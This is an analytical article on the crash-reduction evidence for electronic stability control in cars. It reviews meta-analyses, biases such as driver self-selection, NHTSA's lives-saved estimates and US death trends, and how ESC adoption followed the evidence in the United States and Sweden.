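NHTSA's four evaluations use similar methods in a single country. Other researchers have combined American results with those from Europe, Japan, Canada and Australasia, and they also find large reductions in crashes. The most critical of them, af Wåhlberg and Dorn, get averages much like the others' but argue that hidden biases may have inflated the results of the underlying studies.

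### The earlier reviews

The 2007 review *The effectiveness of electronic stability control in reducing real-world crashes* found that ESC cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about 30 to 50 percent for cars and 50 to 70 percent for SUVs, and fatal rollovers by 70 to 90 percent for both. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, still quotes these figures, although Kahane, using a larger sample, later estimated the rollover reduction for cars at 60 percent.

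SWOV also quotes a 2008 meta-analysis by Erke, which combined eight studies and found 49 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes, 13 percent fewer head-on crashes and 32 percent fewer fatal collisions between vehicles. Erke thought some of the effects looked too large. If 60 percent of single-vehicle crashes began with a skid, for example, ESC would have to prevent more than 80 percent of those crashes to cut the total by 49 percent. Erke also saw signs that the single-vehicle results were affected by publication bias, which arises when studies that find little effect are less likely to be published.

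Høye (2011), in *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes*, updated this work with 12 studies and found smaller reductions: 50 percent for rollovers, 40 percent for running off the road and 25 percent for single-vehicle crashes. Høye considered even these estimates somewhat too high, especially for non-fatal crashes.

In a later Norwegian summary of 20 studies, quoted in *Hvordan påvirker førerstøttesystemene ulykkesrisikoen?* (Høye, Milch and Egner, 2023), the reduction was 26 percent for fatal crashes and 47 percent for running off the road. The 95 percent interval for the second figure is 46 to 48 percent. Such a narrow interval is justified only if every study measured the same effect, which they clearly did not.

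### How much the results disagree

For their 2024 meta-analysis, af Wåhlberg and Dorn collected 172 results from 57 samples in 23 studies. One study can supply several samples, such as one for each American state. The table gives the averages for results with enough data to calculate their precision.

| Type of crash | Samples | Odds ratio (confidence interval) | Reduction | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
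| Rollovers | 20 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.40) | 70% | 84% |
| Running off the road | 14 | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) | 60% | 87% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | 8 | 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64) | 44% | 66% |
| Severe injury crashes | 10 | 0.47 (0.39 to 0.57) | 53% | 0% |
| All injury crashes | 11 | 0.68 (0.62 to 0.76) | 32% | 57% |
| Collisions between vehicles | 20 | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.92) | 13% | 73% |
| All police-reported crashes* | 16 | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.86) | 18% | 61% |

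*Excluding the comparison crashes, so the drop in total crashes is smaller.

Even if ESC worked equally well everywhere, studies would get different figures, because each has a limited number of crashes. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond what chance would produce. To measure it, statisticians first calculate

Q = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / sᵢ²

where yᵢ is the logarithm of the odds ratio in sample i, sᵢ is its standard error and ȳ is the weighted average. A result far from the average adds a lot to Q if it is precise and little if it is not. If k samples all measured the same effect, Q would be about k − 1. I² is the share of Q above that level:

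I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For rollovers, Q is 121.9 and k is 20, so I² is (121.9 − 19) / 121.9, or 84 percent. Chance therefore explains only about a sixth of the variation. The results vary in the size of the benefit, but all 22 rollover results in the full collection are reductions, ranging from 13 to 100 percent.

All 14 of the run-off-road results come from Dang's 2007 study, which covered cars and LTVs in seven states. The results disagree partly because ESC helped LTVs much more than cars. In a simple unweighted calculation, that difference accounts for about 70 percent of the variance among them. Differences in method cannot be the cause, because Dang used one method throughout. The average of 0.40 does not independently confirm her findings, since it is calculated from them. Fourteen of the 22 rollover results are also hers.

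Differences between countries are harder to explain. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's collection includes a 2013 study by Fildes and colleagues, who compared all cars with ESC to all cars without it in six countries, using rear-end crashes as the baseline. The first two columns of figures show the changes they found in injury crashes, and the last shows how far single-vehicle crashes fell relative to collisions between vehicles.

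| Country | Single-vehicle crashes | Collisions between vehicles | Single-vehicle relative to collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | −14% | +7% | −20% |
| Britain | −18% | −3% | −15% |
| Australia | −21% | +0.5% | −21% |
| New Zealand | −31% | +4% | −34% |
| Italy | −44% | −14.5% | −35% |
| Sweden | −54% | −24.5% | −39% |

Single-vehicle crashes fell most in Italy and Sweden, where collisions between vehicles also fell most. This suggests that something besides ESC affected both figures, such as a difference in how often the two groups of cars had rear-end crashes. Dividing one change by the other removes any shared error and narrows the range of reductions from 14–54 percent to 15–39 percent. The division also removes any real benefit that ESC has in collisions, so the figures in the last column may be too low. The Italian figures are doubtful because 74 percent of the cars supposedly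 had ESC, and af Wåhlberg and Dorn left those figures out of their analysis.

### Safer drivers

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn reason that self-selection, in which safer drivers choose cars with ESC, should have been strongest while ESC was rare, and that the measured benefit should have shrunk as ESC spread to ordinary buyers.

They found that the benefit shrank by 0.45 percentage points a year, or about 6 points between the earliest and latest samples. The trend was statistically significant in one of their analyses but not in another, and they call the support for their hypothesis "very weak". They also tested whether the benefit was smaller in samples where more of the cars had ESC, but the direction of the effect differs between their tables.

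Neither test could have settled the question, because estimates might also fall over time if newer vehicles are more stable without ESC, as Sivinski suggested. A reviewer of the paper also pointed out that the first buyers may have wanted a luxury brand and cared little about its safety equipment, in which case self-selection could make the estimates rise over time.

A Danish study tests this more directly because it has data on the drivers. *Effekt af elektronisk stabilitetskontrol på personbilers eneuheld* (Hels, Lyckegaard and Bernhoft, 2013) examined 13,636 cars in injury accidents from 2004 to 2011. Of the cars with ESC, 172 were in single-vehicle accidents and 2,949 in other accidents. Of the cars without it, 1,324 were in single-vehicle accidents and 9,191 in other accidents. The odds ratio is (172/2,949) / (1,324/9,191), or 0.40, an apparent reduction of 60 percent.

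The team then adjusted for the driver's age, sex, experience, alcohol level, seat belt use and whether they had a valid licence, and for features of the car and road. The odds ratio rose to 0.66, with a 95 percent interval of 0.52 to 0.83. The later journal version, *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* (2015), reports an odds ratio of 0.69. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from other differences between the two groups.

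Those differences may have been in the cars rather than the drivers. In the Danish regression, each later year of registration multiplied the odds of a single-vehicle accident by 0.95, and each extra 100 kilograms multiplied them by 0.93. If the cars with ESC were typically five years newer and 300 kilograms heavier, these two factors would lower the odds ratio to 0.95⁵ × 0.93³ = 0.62 even if ESC did nothing, which is about the size of the whole correction. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn used the unadjusted 60 percent in their meta-analysis, then called the study an anomaly because its effects were so large. The adjusted reduction of 31 to 34 percent is slightly below their average of 38 percent for single-vehicle injury crashes.

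Webb and the other NHTSA evaluators avoided much of this problem by leaving out cars on which ESC was optional. Some careful drivers may have chosen a model because ESC was standard on it, but this could produce a large effect only if each model's buyers changed sharply from one year to the next. Adjusting for drivers' age and sex did not noticeably shrink Dang's estimates.

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn reply that matching the cars does not ensure that their drivers are alike. They recommend assigning cars to drivers at random, as in the Munich taxi experiment with anti-lock brakes, or studying a company fleet, where drivers do not choose their own cars. Either approach would provide better evidence than any study of ESC so far.

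Their own results fit the theory poorly, though. If self-selection strongly inflated the estimates, comparisons of all cars should show larger benefits than comparisons of matched models, because their buyers differ more. Instead, matched samples gave estimates about 14 percentage points higher. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn had predicted this, arguing that matching reduces random variation and so increases effect sizes that divide a difference by the spread of the data. But an odds ratio does not divide by the spread, so this explains little. The 14-point gap is approximate, since 35 of the 41 matched samples are American and different samples cover different types of crash. Matched samples still had larger effects after af Wåhlberg and Dorn put the crash types on a common scale.

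### Bolder driving

ESC might also make drivers take more risks, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. Crash studies would miss any resulting harm if the extra crashes were of the type used for comparison, or if drivers changed their habits only after the study ended.

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn expected adaptation to make the benefit smaller in longer studies, but the benefit fell by only 0.1 percentage points for each extra year a study covered. This is a weak test, because a study can cover ten years of crashes without including many drivers who have had ESC for a long time. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn acknowledge that they could not separate adaptation from self-selection, since both would make the benefit decline over time.

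Surveys give more reason for concern. Forward, Vadeby and Wiklund (2011), in *Car drivers’ perceptions of electronic stability control (ESC) systems*, sent questionnaires to 2,000 Swedish drivers, half of whom had ESC. Vadeby (2009), in *Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems*, reports that 959 replied. The drivers imagined a badly rutted country road in pouring rain, with large puddles and a limit of 90 km/h, and rated how likely they would be to drive at 90 in a car with ESC and in one without it. They rated themselves more likely to do so with ESC.

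Vadeby points out that the survey measured what people said they would do, not how they drove. Asking the same person both questions also makes the purpose of the comparison fairly obvious. Some drivers may have been describing what they thought the system was for.

In a Canadian telephone survey of 1,017 owners of cars with ESC, only 63 percent knew that their car had it. Of those, 23 percent had noticed lasting changes in their driving, or about one in seven of all the owners. These changes were not necessarily for the worse.

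Høye and colleagues conclude that ESC probably has little or no effect on driver behaviour. Drivers do not notice it in normal traffic, and it gives them no obvious advantage, such as being able to drive faster. ESC plausibly differs in this way from anti-lock brakes, which a driver can feel through the pedal.

In the Swedish survey, about 90 percent of drivers with ESC knew that they had it, but more than 35 percent of drivers without it wrongly thought that they did. If believing they have ESC makes people take more risks, some drivers without it are taking those risks too, and their extra crashes make ESC look more effective than it is.

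The error is probably small. Suppose that believing in ESC raises the risk of running off the road by 10 percent. The average risk then rises by 9 percent among drivers with ESC and by 3.5 percent among those without it. A measured reduction of 40 percent would be a reduction of about 38 percent (1 − 0.6 × 1.035) compared with a world in which nobody had heard of ESC.

### Narrow definitions of a relevant crash

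Researchers can make ESC look more effective by counting only the crashes it is most likely to prevent. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn cite the example of Chouinard and Lécuyer's study of more than a million Canadian crashes from 2000 to 2005, in which ESC cut "ESC-sensitive" crashes, such as those involving skidding, swerving or running off the road, by 41.1 percent, but all crashes by only 9.7 percent.

The two figures are consistent, because ESC-sensitive crashes made up 23.7 percent of the total. ESC-sensitive crashes are useful for testing whether ESC works as expected. In the Canadian data, ESC prevented 51 percent of these crashes on ice, snow and slush, compared with 36 percent on dry or wet roads.

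To test whether studies with narrower definitions of relevant crashes found larger effects, af Wåhlberg and Dorn calculated what share of each sample's crashes counted as relevant. Samples with smaller shares did show larger reductions, but the correlation was statistically significant only for rollovers, at 0.69. Part of that correlation may be circular, because the share seems to include crashes of cars with ESC. If it does, the more rollovers ESC prevents, the smaller the share will be, however researchers define a rollover.

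Narrow definitions can be misleading if ESC changes how police describe a crash. A car that ESC keeps from spinning on ice may still leave the road. If the police don't record a loss of control, the number of loss-of-control crashes falls even though the car still crashed. Counts of rollovers and run-off-road crashes are more reliable because they depend on what happened to the vehicle, not on a judgement about why.

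### Overlapping data and missing counts

Several teams analysed the same American crashes, and the Swedish team published successive versions of one dataset. A reviewer who treats these as independent studies will be too confident in the average. Counting one study twice, for example, shrinks its apparent standard error by 29 percent without changing its result. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn criticise Høye for including both Farmer's 2006 study and Dang's 2007 study, which overlap heavily.

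They left some overlap in their own data. They excluded Dang's fatal crashes because Kahane's later study covers them, but kept Green and Woodrooffe's, which come from the same national database and from years that Kahane also used. They admit that some of their results may not be fully independent.

A more serious obstacle is that most of the studies give the total number of crashes but not the number behind each result, so a reviewer cannot tell how precise each result is. Dang did publish her counts, and her fatal data for cars contain 1,318 crashes but only 48 rollovers. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio for rollovers is 0.35. A reviewer who had only the totals with and without ESC might estimate it at about 0.06, which would give the rollover result roughly 40 times too much weight.

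Af Wåhlberg and Dorn suspect that Erke and Høye used totals in this way, which would make their confidence intervals much too narrow. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn mostly had to use totals or unweighted averages in their own tests of self-selection and adaptation, which is one reason those tests are so inconclusive.

They also checked for publication bias with Egger's test, a test for larger effects in smaller samples. The result was significant for run-off-road crashes and for all injury crashes, but not for the other five categories. Publication bias cannot explain the run-off-road result, because Dang published all 14 figures in the same report. That result more likely arose because her LTV samples were smaller than her car samples and ESC helped LTVs more.

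### How much bias would explain the rollover result

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn found that only some samples fitted the hypothesis that the effects were inflated. They still accept that ESC cuts certain types of crash by more than 30 percent, but do not think anyone can give an exact figure. In a separate analysis of US death totals, *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), they found much smaller effects.

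For ESC to have had no effect on rollovers, bias would have to produce the whole pooled odds ratio of 0.30. Suppose that some drivers have m times the usual risk of rolling over, relative to their risk of a comparison crash. If they make up a share p₁ of drivers with ESC and p₀ of drivers without it, a useless system would appear to have an odds ratio of

(1 + p₁(m − 1)) / (1 + p₀(m − 1))

The Danish regression gives some idea of m, although it covers all single-vehicle accidents. Drivers in their first two years had 2.21 times the odds of drivers with more than ten years' experience. Even if all the drivers without ESC were novices and none of those with it were, the odds ratio would fall only to 0.45. For drivers without a valid licence, m is 3.28, so the ratio would reach 0.30 only if practically everyone without ESC lacked a valid licence and everyone with ESC had one. For drivers not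 wearing a seat belt, m is 4.89, so about 59 percent of drivers without ESC would have to be unbelted and none of those with it.

A more realistic gap would be 20 percent unbelted without ESC and 10 percent with it. This gives an odds ratio of 1.39/1.78, or 0.78. Removing that bias from the pooled result leaves 0.30/0.78, or 0.39, which is still a 61 percent reduction.

A harsher test applies the entire Danish correction, which multiplied the odds ratio by about 1.7, and also assumes that bolder driving raised comparison crashes by 10 percent. Together these multiply the odds ratio by 1.87. The pooled reduction in rollovers falls from 70 to about 43 percent. Kahane's estimates for fatal rollovers fall from 74 to 51 percent for LTVs and from 60 to 25 percent for cars. The lower end of Kahane's interval for cars, a 49 percent reduction, would fall to about 5 percent. But the full Danish correction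 is too severe for Kahane's data, because it includes differences in age and weight, most of which had already been removed by matching the models.

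## What national death totals show

If ESC saves as many lives as the matched comparisons suggest, a country's death totals should fall as the system spreads. Totals cover every driver, so they avoid the problem that careful people may choose cars with ESC. But they also reflect everything else that affects road deaths, such as drinking, speed and the economy.

### How large a fall to expect

The United States has required ESC on every new light vehicle since the 2012 model year, but people keep cars for a long time. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016), 47 percent of the vehicles registered in 2014 were models on which ESC was standard or optional. The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, did not expect the share to reach 95 percent until 2032. These figures slightly overstate how many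 vehicles have ESC, because some buyers declined the option.

Suppose a share s of vehicles has ESC, and ESC cuts a certain type of death by a fraction E. If the vehicles would otherwise be equally risky, then

expected fall in deaths = s × E

The table applies this to Kahane's 2014 estimates for NHTSA. For cars and LTVs combined, the estimated reductions are about 70 percent for first-event rollovers and 46 percent for single-vehicle crashes. First-event rollovers account for about a third of all rollover deaths, so the percentage fall in all rollover deaths should be about a third as large. The 2010 fleet share is af Wåhlberg and Dorn's figure, and the 2021 share assumes steady growth between 2014 and 2032.

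| Year | Vehicles with ESC | First-event rollover deaths | All rollover deaths | Single-vehicle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17% | −12% | −4% | −8% |
| 2014 | 47% | −33% | −11% | −22% |
| 2021 | 66% | −46% | −15% | −30% |
| 2032 | 95% | −67% | −22% | −44% |

The figures for all rollovers are probably a little low, because ESC also prevents some skids in which a vehicle hits something and then rolls over. Even so, a 4 percent fall in total rollover deaths by 2010 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes. Single-vehicle deaths should show the effect more clearly, especially by 2021.

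### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

NHTSA publishes its own estimates of how many lives ESC saves. It starts with F, the number of people who died in single-vehicle crashes of vehicles with ESC. If D people would have died without the system, then F = D × (1 − E), and the number saved is

D − F = F × E / (1 − E)

NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) reports that 1,411 car occupants and 861 LTV occupants died in 2015 in single-vehicle crashes of vehicles with standard ESC. These counts exclude crashes that began when the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal. Kahane's effectiveness estimates for these crashes are 37.8 percent for cars and 55.9 percent for LTVs. The formula gives 857 lives saved in cars and 1,091 in LTVs, which sum to 1,949 before rounding.

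| Year | Estimated lives saved |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 682 |
| 2011 | 896 |
| 2012 | 1,225 |
| 2013 | 1,380 |
| 2014 | 1,575 |
| 2015 | 1,949 |

The 2010 figure comes from NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2010–2014* (2016). The note's yearly estimates add up to 5,749, but it gives the five-year total as just over 4,100, which leaves out 2014. IIHS repeated the lower figure.

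NHTSA calculates these numbers from the matched comparisons, so they cannot confirm those comparisons. The formula would even produce a larger number if ESC did nothing. Suppose 2,000 people would die in cars with ESC if the system were useless. If ESC cuts deaths by 37.8 percent, 1,244 people die and the formula correctly gives 756 lives saved. If it has no effect, all 2,000 die and the formula gives 1,215. The rise from 682 to 1,949 therefore shows that more people were driving, and dying in, vehicles with ESC, but not that the system was working.

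The estimates are also less precise than they look. Using the lower and upper ends of Kahane's 95 percent intervals, the 2015 figure would range from about 1,470 to about 2,500. NHTSA assumes that ESC reduces deaths by the same percentage as it reduces vehicles involved in fatal crashes. It leaves out any lives saved in collisions between vehicles, as well as vehicles on which ESC was optional, in which another 1,351 people died in 2015. If all of those vehicles had ESC, the same formula would add about 1,100 lives saved.

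The 2015 figures provide a prediction to test. The 2,272 deaths in vehicles with standard ESC were 23.2 percent of the relevant deaths, so the total was about 9,800. If NHTSA is right that ESC saved 1,949 people, there would have been about 11,700 deaths without it, which means ESC cut these deaths by about 17 percent. That is less than the 22 percent in the table for 2014, partly because NHTSA ignores optional ESC and partly because older vehicles, most of which lack ESC, have more than their share of fatal crashes.

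### Rollover deaths since 2001

NHTSA's count of rollover deaths shows no obvious benefit from ESC. *The Effect of ESC on Passenger Vehicle Rollover Fatality Trends* (Sivinski, 2014) found that rollovers accounted for about a third of deaths in passenger vehicles each year from 2001 to 2012. The share from first-event rollovers fell slowly, a decline that was statistically significant but too small to stand out on a graph.

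This is roughly what the fleet calculation predicts. In 2010, ESC was standard on only 5 percent of the passenger vehicles in which someone died, and optional on another 7 percent. If ESC had cut total rollover deaths by 4 percent and left other deaths unchanged, the rollover share of deaths would have fallen from 33.3 to about 32.4 percent.

Sivinski therefore looked separately at vehicles no more than five years old, which were much more likely to have ESC by 2012. The table shows rollover deaths as a percentage of all deaths in these vehicles. The last row is the difference between the first two.

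| Deaths in vehicles up to five years old | 2001 | 2012 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollovers | 38.3% | 24.6% | −36% |
| First-event rollovers | 15.7% | 4.9% | −69% |
| Rollovers after another event | 22.6% | 19.7% | −13% |

The share fell most for the rollovers that ESC should prevent. Sivinski cautions that other improvements also contributed, including side curtain air bags, stronger window glazing and vehicles that are harder to tip. Curtain air bags and glazing protect people in both kinds of rollover, so they do not easily explain why one share fell much more than the other. Vehicles that are harder to tip are a more plausible alternative explanation than either of these.

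ESC probably accounts for much, but not all, of the decline. By NHTSA's figures, carmakers fitted it to an average of 87 percent of LTVs and 68 percent of cars from the 2008 to 2012 model years. Kahane's estimates imply that ESC alone would have lowered the share from 15.7 to about 8 percent if cars and LTVs had contributed equally to first-event rollover deaths. The share fell to 4.9 percent, so something else must have helped.

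Sivinski also reports that deaths fell 91 percent, from 1,527 to 144. He describes these as deaths in all rollovers, but the numbers fit his percentages only if they are deaths in first-event rollovers. If they covered all rollovers, his percentages would imply that fewer than 600 people died in newer vehicles in crashes of any kind in 2012. The 91 percent also greatly overstates what ESC could have done, because his figures imply that deaths in newer vehicles from all crashes fell by about 70 percent, from roughly 9,700 to 2,900, perhaps partly because people bought fewer new cars during the recession.

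The rollover share of deaths rose in vehicles more than five years old. This affects the total because three-quarters of the deaths in Sivinski's data were in these older vehicles. Sivinski does not try to explain the rise. Perhaps SUVs from the 1990s, which tipped easily and had no ESC, made up a larger share of the older vehicles by 2012.

In newer data from Webb, single-vehicle rollovers accounted for about 25 percent of passenger vehicle occupant deaths from 1982 to 2021. This is a forty-year average, and most of those years came before ESC was common, so it does not show whether the share has fallen recently.

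### The study of national trends

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn tested whether death rates had fallen as much as the earlier studies implied. They used US data from 1991 to 2021 on fatal crashes, how much people drove, the share of vehicles with ESC and other factors that might affect deaths. They then compared the trends in single-vehicle crashes, rollovers and all fatal crashes with projections based on published estimates of ESC's effectiveness.

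Most of the relevant crash rates were already falling before ESC arrived, and they fell more slowly afterwards. Some of the later trends were consistent with a benefit, but a much smaller one than projected. For rollovers, the effect was at most two-thirds of earlier estimates. If that applies to Kahane's figures for first-event rollovers, ESC prevents at most 49 percent of them in LTVs and 40 percent in cars. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes, and their result for all fatal crashes depended on how they analysed the data.

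They attribute the gap to two errors in the earlier studies: using induced exposure and sampling drivers who had chosen their own cars. Induced exposure cannot be the main reason, because Farmer did not use it and still found a 49 percent reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes per registered vehicle. Self-selection could affect his study too, though he limited its effect by comparing versions of the same model.

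It is also hard to see how ESC could prevent rollovers but have no effect on single-vehicle crashes, because most first-event rollovers are single-vehicle crashes. In Dang's fatal crash data, rollovers made up 35 percent of the run-off-road crashes of vehicles without ESC. If two-thirds of vehicles had ESC, and it prevented 45 percent of those rollovers but no other crashes, run-off-road crashes would fall by about 10 percent (0.35 × 0.45 × 0.66). A study of national trends could easily miss a fall of that size, so not detecting an effect on single-vehicle crashes is weak evidence that there is none. It is stronger evidence against the 30 percent fall that Kahane's estimates imply by 2021.

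Af Wåhlberg and Dorn add that other factors, such as the number of vehicles per capita, could explain the trends that seemed to fit a benefit from ESC. Any study of national trends has this problem, including theirs. Data from 1991 to 2021 provide only 31 annual values for each crash rate, and many things that rise or fall steadily over that period will fit them well. A matched comparison has the advantage of comparing vehicles with and without ESC in the same years, with the same economy, police and weather.

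### Changes that could hide the benefit

For the matched studies to be right, other improvements in road safety must have slowed as ESC spread. A 30 percent fall from 2000 to 2021 is about 1.7 percent a year. If single-vehicle death rates had been falling by 2 percent a year for other reasons, and those improvements slowed to 0.3 percent a year, the overall trend would look as if ESC had done nothing.

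The earlier improvements probably slowed somewhat. More Americans began wearing seat belts during the 1990s and more cars had air bags, but the gains from such equipment shrink once most people use it. To cancel a 30 percent reduction completely, though, the slowdown would have to be large enough that the underlying risk in 2021 was 43 percent higher than if the earlier improvements had continued.

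The ageing of cars without ESC explains part of the gap. Sivinski found that the average age of vehicles in fatal crashes rose sharply from about 2007, perhaps because of the recession or because cars were lasting longer. The average age of all registered vehicles rose less sharply. Newer vehicles therefore made up a shrinking share of vehicles in fatal crashes relative to their share of registered vehicles, as one would expect if they were safer. A projection of how much ESC should have lowered deaths by a given year would therefore be too high if it were based on the share of registered vehicles with ESC, even if the effectiveness estimate were correct.

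Americans also bought more SUVs and pickups. In Webb's regression, a crash is about 1.7 times as likely to be a first-event rollover for a light truck or van as for a car at the same speed. If light trucks and vans went from 35 to 50 percent of the vehicles in crashes, rollovers would rise by about 9 percent. That would offset some of the benefit of electronic stability control, though newer SUVs are harder to tip over than older ones.

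Faster driving could also hide some of the benefit of electronic stability control, but probably not most of it. Webb estimates that each extra mile per hour raises the odds that a crash is a first-event rollover by 4.7 percent, so average speeds before a crash would have to rise by about 9 mph to cancel the 33 percent fall in these rollovers expected by 2014.

Drinking is a factor in a larger share of single-vehicle crashes than of most others, because drunk drivers often run off the road without involving anyone else. If drunk drivers accounted for 40 percent of single-vehicle deaths, a 10 percent rise in drink-driving would raise those deaths by 4 percent, which is far too little by itself to hide the expected benefit of electronic stability control.

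The last two years of af Wåhlberg and Dorn's data are also unusual, because US road deaths jumped during the pandemic. According to the trade magazine Global Highways, the death rate in 2024 was the lowest since 2019 but still above the average for the seven years before the pandemic. More vehicles had ESC in 2024 than in any of those seven years, so other changes can outweigh its effect on the total.

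Together, these changes could account for much of the difference between the projected and actual trends, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it. Another possibility is that ESC works about as well in newer cars as the matched studies found, but less well as cars age. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn suggest that people who buy older cars may drive differently and benefit less. Worn tyres could also reduce the benefit. NHTSA acknowledges that its effectiveness estimates mostly reflect newer vehicles and will change as vehicles with ESC age. The Michigan study by Green and Woodrooffe found a somewhat larger benefit when it counted only cars up to three years old, which gives this idea a little support.

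Webb's evaluation for NHTSA, published almost two years after the study of national trends, again compares matched models, so it does not settle the disagreement. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn recommend repeating their study in other countries, such as several members of the European Union, that have good crash data and many cars with ESC. If ESC spread at different times in different countries, researchers would have the comparison group that a study of one country lacks, and could check whether single-vehicle deaths fell earlier where ESC spread earlier.

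## How adoption and the evidence moved together

The study of national trends came out in 2023, more than a decade after ESC became compulsory on new American cars, so the people who decided to build, buy or require it relied on earlier evidence. ESC was on sale for eight years before the first field studies appeared. The dates after that fit the usual account, in which researchers measured a large benefit from 2003 onwards and carmakers and governments responded.

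### The first eight years

Mercedes-Benz made ESC standard on its S 600 coupé in March 1995. The S-Class saloon and SL roadster followed a few months later, according to Autocar Professional's *Mercedes-Benz celebrates life-saving ESP*, but buyers of the V8 versions at first had to order ESC as an extra. ESC might have stayed on expensive cars for much longer if a small Mercedes had not overturned.

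The A-Class was Mercedes-Benz's first compact car. On 21 October 1997, days after its launch, testers from the Swedish magazine Teknikens Värld put one through the sudden swerve a driver would make to avoid an elk, and it overturned. CarSifu's *Cars are safer today, thanks to Mercedes-Benz's infamous elk test* (2018) calls the result a marketing disaster, and a business-school case study by Diermeier and Marechal (2003) describes how press coverage across Europe threatened the launch. The A-Class completed the manoeuvre when fitted with ESC, and Mercedes-Benz's *Car Safety* reports that the company made ESC standard on the model from February 1998 and added it free to the 18,000 cars already delivered.

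Anyone could see the difference, which helps explain why the episode did so much for ESC. But it was thin evidence, because it involved one tall car in one manoeuvre and didn't show how often owners would need to swerve like that. Mercedes also needed to rescue the car's launch, so it had good reason to fit ESC regardless of how much the system helped the average driver.

By about 2000, Mercedes and BMW had made ESC standard on nearly all their cars. They had track tests, but no published comparison of crashes with and without ESC. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) estimates that 10 percent of new American vehicles had ESC in the 2003 model year, an initial share that field studies cannot explain.

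### Study dates beside fitment rates

The table lists the main studies alongside the fitment rate, the share of new vehicles sold with ESC. American figures are for model years, which usually begin the previous autumn. Those from 2004 onwards are new calculations from NHTSA's figures for cars and LTVs.

| Year | New crash evidence | Fitment rate | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2002 | No field studies | Low outside luxury cars | Mercedes and BMW make ESC standard |
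| 2003 | First studies from Japan and Sweden | US 10%, Sweden 15%, Denmark 30%, Australia 5% | Swedish campaign and Danish tax deduction begin |
| 2004 | First studies by Farmer and Dang | US 17%, Australia 10% | |
| 2005 | | US 18%, Britain nearly 30% | US Congress orders a rollover rule |
| 2006 | Farmer's second study, Green and Woodrooffe's study, Swedish follow-up | US 27%, Australia 15% | US proposal |
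| 2007 | Dang's final study | US 38%, Sweden over 90% | US rule |
| 2008 | Erke's meta-analysis | US 47%, Australia 60%, Denmark 90%, Sweden 96 to 98% | UN standard |
| 2009 | | US 65% | EU and Australia settle their dates |

The American adoption rate rose by only about two percentage points in 2005, then by about nine in 2006 and eleven in 2007. If the studies had had an immediate effect, the rate should have jumped right after 2004.

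Carmakers decide a model's equipment years before they sell it, so some delay is to be expected. For example, Toyota settled the specification of the 2008 Corolla for Australia in 2005 and did not consider ESC then, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development and Local Government's *Regulation Impact Statement for the Control of Vehicle Stability* (2009). A carmaker convinced by the studies of 2003 and 2004 might therefore not have changed most of its models until 2006 or later. But the overall timing would also fit any other cause that arose in 2004 or 2005, so it is weak evidence that the studies drove adoption.

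Comparing vehicle types is more informative. Dang (2004), Farmer (2006) and the Michigan team (2006) all found that ESC prevented a larger share of single-vehicle crashes in SUVs than in cars. In the 2004 model year, about one in six new vehicles of each type had ESC. NHTSA's figures show that the rates diverged after that.

| Model year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
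| LTVs with ESC | 22% | 34% | 53% | 69% | 85% |
| Cars with ESC | 14% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 47% |

ESC fitment rose first in LTVs, where the measured benefit was largest. Fitment in cars rose only about nine percentage points between 2004 and 2008, even though the same studies had found that ESC prevented at least 30 percent of cars' single-vehicle crashes. The car rate then almost doubled in 2009, the first model year covered by the US requirement. The pattern for LTVs fits a response to evidence, but for cars it looks more like a response to the law.

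### How Sweden reached 90 percent without a law

Sweden began promoting ESC in mid-2003, when about 15 percent of new cars there had it. Four years later the figure was over 90 percent, and by late 2008 it was about 98 percent. No law required ESC, but government agencies, insurers and the car trade all took part in promoting it.

The campaign began in the same year as the first Swedish results. Swedish researchers later estimated that ESC in every car would prevent 80 to 100 of Sweden's about 500 vehicle-related deaths a year. They recommended making it standard on every new car.

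Several of these researchers could act on their own findings. Claes Tingvall, who co-wrote the first study, was director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration and chaired Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. Anders Lie, another co-author, also worked for the Road Administration. Anders Kullgren, who co-wrote the 2006 follow-up, worked at Folksam, one of Sweden's largest insurers. These roles help explain why Sweden moved so quickly, but they also mean that the officials promoting ESC were not independent judges of the Swedish evidence.

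The Road Administration's main tool was its own spending on cars. *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009), by the European road safety group ETSC, describes the rules for cars used on official business. Any car rented for less than six months had to have ESC, five Euro NCAP stars for occupant protection and a seat belt reminder for the driver. For longer rentals, the agency added requirements, including a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

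Other public bodies and private companies adopted the same rules. Hertz, Avis and Europcar then began upgrading their whole fleets so they could offer every customer a car that met the Road Administration's standard. Folksam also put pressure on private buyers. To qualify as safe in its 2007 guide, which covered 172 models, a car needed either a good enough record in real accidents or all three of five stars, approved whiplash protection and ESC.

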